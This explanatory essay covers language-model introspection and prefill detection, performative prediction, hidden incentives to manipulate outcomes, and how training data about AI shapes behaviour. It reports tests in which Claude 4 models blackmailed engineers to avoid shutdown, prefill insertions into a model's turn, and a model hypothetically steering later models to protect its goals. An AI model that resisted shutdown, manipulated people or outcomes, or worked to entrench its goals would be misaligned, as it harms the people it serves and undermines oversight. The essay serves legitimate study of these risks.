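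Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran larger tests on newer models. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text in favour of the other option. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful instructions, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

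Noticing an insertion and resisting it turned out to be different abilities. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Where the inserted text was | Noticed it but went along with it | Didn't notice it but returned to its own preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| The reasoning | 11% | 25% |

An unfamiliar style mostly affected whether models detected the inserted text, while an unfamiliar preference mostly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without identifying the inserted words as someone else's, perhaps just by producing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

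The results were messier in long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Some models noticed hidden formatting marks that the testing software had left. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration.

These findings make it hard to say how much models know about their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models might be matching surface cues, and that behaviour alone can't establish introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is unusual in their activity but can't reliably identify it. The forced-word test is less open to both objections, because Lindsey changed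 the network's activity directly and only the matching word had the effect. But it shows only a narrow ability to check one word against one earlier state.

### Predicting a speaker and speaking as one

While a language model reads a user's message, it computes probabilities for each next word, much as someone watching a friend reach for a cup predicts the movement. These predictions don't become output, because the software discards the probabilities and starts sampling tokens only when the user's turn ends. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. The software stops sampling when the model produces the token that ends its own turn. If sampling continued, the same network could write the user's reply as well.

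The table compares this arrangement with the two weights in active inference, reflex gain and ascending precision.

| | Brain, in active inference | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What turns a prediction into an action | Reflex arcs, which remove the error | Software, which draws a token |
| What prevents it from carrying out predictions about others | Low reflex gain | Software, which draws no tokens in the user's turn |
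| What limits the influence of its own actions on its beliefs | Low ascending precision | No explicit setting, only what the network has learned |
| What shows who is acting | Unsettled | Markers in the text |

Sampling a token has no equivalent of reflex gain. A reflex can be weak or strong, and it works on a mismatch that shrinks as the arm moves, whereas a token appears whole or not at all, and is equally part of the text whether its probability was 2% or 98%. Users can adjust a setting called temperature to make unlikely tokens more or less common, but this only affects which token appears. Language models also don't share the problem of the person who can't start to move, because they receive no sensory evidence of their own silence that would have to be turned down before a token could appear.

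Sensory attenuation and the remedy for self-delusion discount different things. Ascending precision still looks like a better match, since a model that gave less weight to its own earlier words would be less prone to delusion and to repeating its mistakes. But an imitator that treats its choice as an intervention ignores the choice and gives full weight to the result, so a losing pull lowers its confidence in arm 3 to 8%. Sensory attenuation gives less weight to the result, which in movement is the felt position of the limb, and a gambler who did the same would learn very little from losing.

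The markers label who is acting, something the theory of the brain has trouble with, but these labels can be false. For example, a prefill puts someone else's words under the model's own marker, and models often continue them, a little as people in the rubber hand illusion push towards the fake hand.

Labels alone don't explain why a model would treat one speaker in a dialogue differently from the others. After pretraining, the network can continue the text of any character, and one common view is that a chatbot is just a character that it predicts particularly often. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that later training, known as post-training, changes this, because it usually trains the network only on the assistant's words. They followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through the process:

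- After pretraining, it was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text.
- After learning from examples of good answers, it was more certain about its own text, but only under the assistant's marker.
- After learning from comparisons between better and worse answers, it was more certain about its own text under any marker.
- Reinforcement learning then widened the gap.

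Post-trained models also select what to say before they start answering. When asked 50 times to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher, the post-trained Llama chose from far fewer options than the pretrained version. When Asvin G. and Lindsey made its answer begin with a different topic, its predictions of the following words became less certain, while the pretrained version's became more certain.

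This is some evidence of a plan that precedes the words, which is roughly what active inference means by an intention. Certainty alone would be weak evidence, because a network's predictions could be just as certain for a very predictable character. The experiments that altered the stored plan are more persuasive, since they changed whether the model treated the words as its own. However, an intention in the brain is also supposed to cause the movement, while a language model's software would draw a token with or without a plan.

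Tool use comes closer to having a gate between prediction and action. When a model writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until other software runs the command, and that software can ask a person for permission first. An unexecuted command is a little like an imagined reach, because the model has produced the whole action but nothing outside the text has changed. However, the command stays in the text that the model reads next, and unless that text also shows that the command never ran, the model may continue as if the file were gone.

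## When a predictor gains from changing what it predicts

In active inference, a brain can reduce prediction error by changing what it senses. Language models also learn by reducing prediction error, and their outputs affect what people do and write. Whether such a model would come to alter the world to suit its predictions depends on how it learns, and especially on whether its training gives it credit for the effects of its outputs.

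### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is performative if it influences the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects the applicant to default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true.

A made-up example shows what can happen when a forecaster learns from outcomes like these. A website announces the probability $p$ that a street party will draw a crowd. People like to go where they expect others to go, so the announcement changes the turnout, and a crowd forms with probability

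$$f(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Announced probability | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |

The announced and actual probabilities agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, the fixed points of $f$.

If the website first shows a forecast of 0.4 for every party, about 35% of the parties draw a crowd. Its owners retrain the forecaster on these results, so it shows 0.35, and then only 28% draw a crowd. Further rounds of retraining lower the forecast to 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and almost zero. A forecaster that starts at 0.6 climbs towards 1 in the same way, and only one that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there.

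Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining no longer changes it. They proved that repeated retraining produces such a model if the penalty for errors has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the outcomes. Otherwise, the model may never settle. If people avoided predicted crowds, so that a forecast of $p$ made the probability of a crowd $1-p$, a forecaster that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a remedy that limits how far each round of retraining can move the model. Here, moving halfway from 0.3 to 0.7 would give a forecast of 0.5, which would match the resulting probability of a crowd.

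A forecaster could instead choose its announcement to minimise its expected log loss, the loss used to pretrain language models. In the original example, announcing 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, while announcing 0 or 1 has a loss of zero because the outcome is then certain. This forecaster would even prefer a false announcement of 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.65, to the true announcement of 0.5.

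Retraining and optimisation both lead to 0 or 1 here, but for different reasons. Retraining stops when the forecasts match the outcomes they produce, however unpredictable those outcomes are. If the formula for the crowd were $2p - 3p^2 + 2p^3$, the same three announcements would come true, but retraining from 0.4 would lead to 0.45, then 0.47, and eventually 0.5, the announcement with the highest expected loss. The optimiser would still choose 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the one with the greatest loss.

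### What the training gives credit for

These examples separate three ways of learning to predict:

| How the forecaster learns | Does it get credit for its influence? | What it announces in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| From fixed records | No | The rate in the records |
| By retraining on outcomes it has affected | No, but its influence builds up over the rounds | 0 or 1, depending on where it started |
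| By optimising over the effects of its announcements | Yes | 0 or 1, because the outcome is then certain |

Active inference optimises actions for their effects, because its equation for action includes how much a signal changes with the action. It therefore favours movements that bring the signal closer to the prediction. However, when someone reaches for a cup, their intention determines which prediction comes true. They aren't seeking the most predictable sensation, which they could probably get by sitting still.

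In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit said that an active inference system without stubborn expectations, such as that of a normal body temperature, would try to make its surroundings more predictable. Kulveit agreed that a language model has no equivalent of these expectations after pretraining, although later training may make some of its beliefs fixed.

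Pretraining mostly fits the first row of the table, because a model can't reduce its loss by changing a web page that already exists. But the web now contains text from earlier models, and developers use models' outputs as training data, so later generations of models partly fit the second row. Reinforcement learning gives a model credit for the effects of its outputs, as when a program it writes passes a test. But the reward is usually for completing the task, which a model can do without making the world easier to predict.

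### Scores that reward false forecasts

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster expects the best score from reporting what it believes. Log loss is proper when forecasts don't affect outcomes, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this property generally fails when forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never exactly matches the outcome probabilities that result from making it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

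An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows why. Suppose that when the forecast probability of heads is $p$, a coin lands heads with probability $0.6 + 0.2p$. Only a forecast of 75% matches the chance of heads it produces. But if the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is about 83%, which raises the actual chance of heads to about 77%. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes the coin more predictable, and the expected penalty falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

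Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, the actual chance of a run equals the forecast when the forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%. Retraining would lead to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any point above it. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 97%, which makes the actual chance of a run about 94%. Its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%. An AI that took the effects of its forecasts into account to optimise its score would therefore make a run very likely, even though the 10% forecast would have been accurate and much less harmful.

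Better scoring rules help only in limited cases. Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the best forecast as close to the truth as they like if there are two outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them. But such a rule makes accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others, so they consider it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

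Asking for a separate forecast under each possible decision can also help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. These conditional forecasts don't change the results they describe, as long as they affect the outcome only through the officials' decision.

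Ordinary scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts, partly because the forecast for the option the officials reject is never tested. Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One makes the forecaster's score depend partly on how well the decision turns out. The other scores the forecaster on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces.

Even perfectly accurate predictions may not be useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes forecasters that influence outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test could tell apart from the real results, and discusses whether such predictions are valuable. If a bank's high interest rates caused exactly the defaults it predicted, its record would be excellent but wouldn't show how many borrowers would have repaid at a lower rate.

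### How a learner can find the incentive

A forecaster may never learn to influence outcomes, even when doing so would improve its score. Abram Demski explored this in a 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to forecast whatever people ask about. Characters in the story worry that its forecasts will become self-fulfilling, and a mathematician explains that the learning process might also cycle without settling.

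A machine could in principle make self-fulfilling forecasts without understanding that it influences anything. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical machine, the Predict-O-Matic, that has learned, as a fact about the world, that its forecasts come true. If it also predicts that announcing one outcome would lead to a different one, the two beliefs conflict, so it revises the forecast until they agree. They agree only at a fixed point, where the outcome it announces is the one it expects to follow from the announcement. This requires a model of how people respond to forecasts, but no concept of a self.

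Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms discover incentives to change what they predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the algorithm wouldn't learn to pursue it even with unlimited training. In their simplest test, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. The program could make a bad prediction now to get an easier task later.

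Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each error, didn't learn to make their future task easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to make their future task easier scored better and spread through the population. With large populations, the programs often learned to do so, even though the measure of success was the same.

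Another test used a game in which a program played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Three of five programs trained with an algorithm called Q-learning, without competition between copies, still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. A program that was cooperating had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation coincided with higher rewards. An algorithm can therefore learn to exploit its influence on later rounds because it treats this correlation as an effect of its current move.

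Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles people would click. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests changed more and faster. In typical runs, only one type of user eventually remained. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can strengthen them. They tried moving each program between copies of its environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This greatly reduced manipulation in the two simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

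These results weaken the argument that gradient descent keeps language models safe from such incentives. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot on real users and keeps the most successful one is doing something similar to population-based training. But the company is probably selecting for users' approval rather than accurate prediction, which would reward a different kind of influence.

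### Closing the loop between use and training

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to connect the use of language models more closely to their training. They foresaw three ways of doing this, from the loosest connection to the tightest:

- Later models learn from web pages that contain earlier models' text.
- Developers train new versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- A model learns continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

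They predicted that tighter loops would give models a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it. For this to happen, successive models would have to be similar enough for a later one to identify with an earlier one. They also expected models to become more aware of themselves. They compared a language model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras, and who could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens was them.

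The examples above support only part of this prediction. If a model often explains recursion with the same metaphor, people may repeat the metaphor online, which makes it easier for the next model to predict. Training then strengthens whatever produced the metaphor, and the world has moved towards the model's predictions. But each round of training still treats the text as given, as the street-party website treated its turnout figures. Retraining alone would just as readily preserve a habit that made text harder to predict, if people copied it.

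Calling this a drive would require more, such as selection between models that have influenced their own data, or a model that accounts for its effects on future training. Continuous learning also makes the prediction more plausible, since Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning programs found a hidden incentive while learning from their own actions. More reassuringly, Oesterheld and colleagues found that under suitable conditions, repeated gradient descent leads to forecasts that come true, and that the starting point, rather than any preference for easy outcomes, determines which of these forecasts it reaches.

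The loop within one conversation is weaker support for the prediction, because it doesn't normally change the network. Kulveit said in the interview that a long conversation might make a model better at acting, but that most of what the model has learned comes from pretraining, where its outputs had no consequences.

### What models read about AI

People's predictions about AI can also influence AI, because models learn from them. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to predict this behaviour from an AI assistant may behave the same way when it acts as one.

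Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most text about AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs facing similar choices and behaving well.

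The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the rest to test whether the effects would generalise.

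| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text is weak evidence of a preference for bad behaviour. Adding millions of documents about badly behaved AIs had only a small effect, which disappeared on the other questions. Removing existing writing about AI gave better evidence that it does harm, although the filter also removed harmless discussion. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

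The benefit also lasted through later training on conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing the bad behaviour earlier may have made it easier for later training to remove. They did only one training run for each set of data, and small models answering two-choice questions may not behave like large models acting on their own.

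Anthropic's researchers found a related effect in much more capable models. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chats. When a model had to act on its own with software tools, they suggest, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect AIs to behave. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude.

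To change these expectations, researchers trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Together, the stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

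Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on good behaviour, using about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples of Claude advising users about their own dilemmas worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. These results show that reasons help models generalise, but they are weaker evidence about self-fulfilling expectations than the results from the stories, because the examples taught the model how to respond in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered.

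In both studies, predictions about AI helped make themselves true, which makes them performative in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. This only partly resembles active inference. A model that predicts how an AI assistant would behave, and then behaves that way, turns a prediction about itself into action. But nothing in this process compares the prediction with the result and acts to reduce the difference, and the model is not rewarded for making the prediction true. The experiments also covered only one cycle. If badly behaved models inspired more writing about bad AIs, and later models learned from it, the effect could grow or fade with each generation, as the website's forecasts did.

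A model in training might also try to influence the next generation on purpose, by considering how its behaviour would affect later models and acting to protect its goals. This would be closer to optimising over effects than anything in the two studies. But the model would be trying to protect its goals rather than make its predictions accurate, so this too would only resemble self-fulfilling prediction in the theory's sense.
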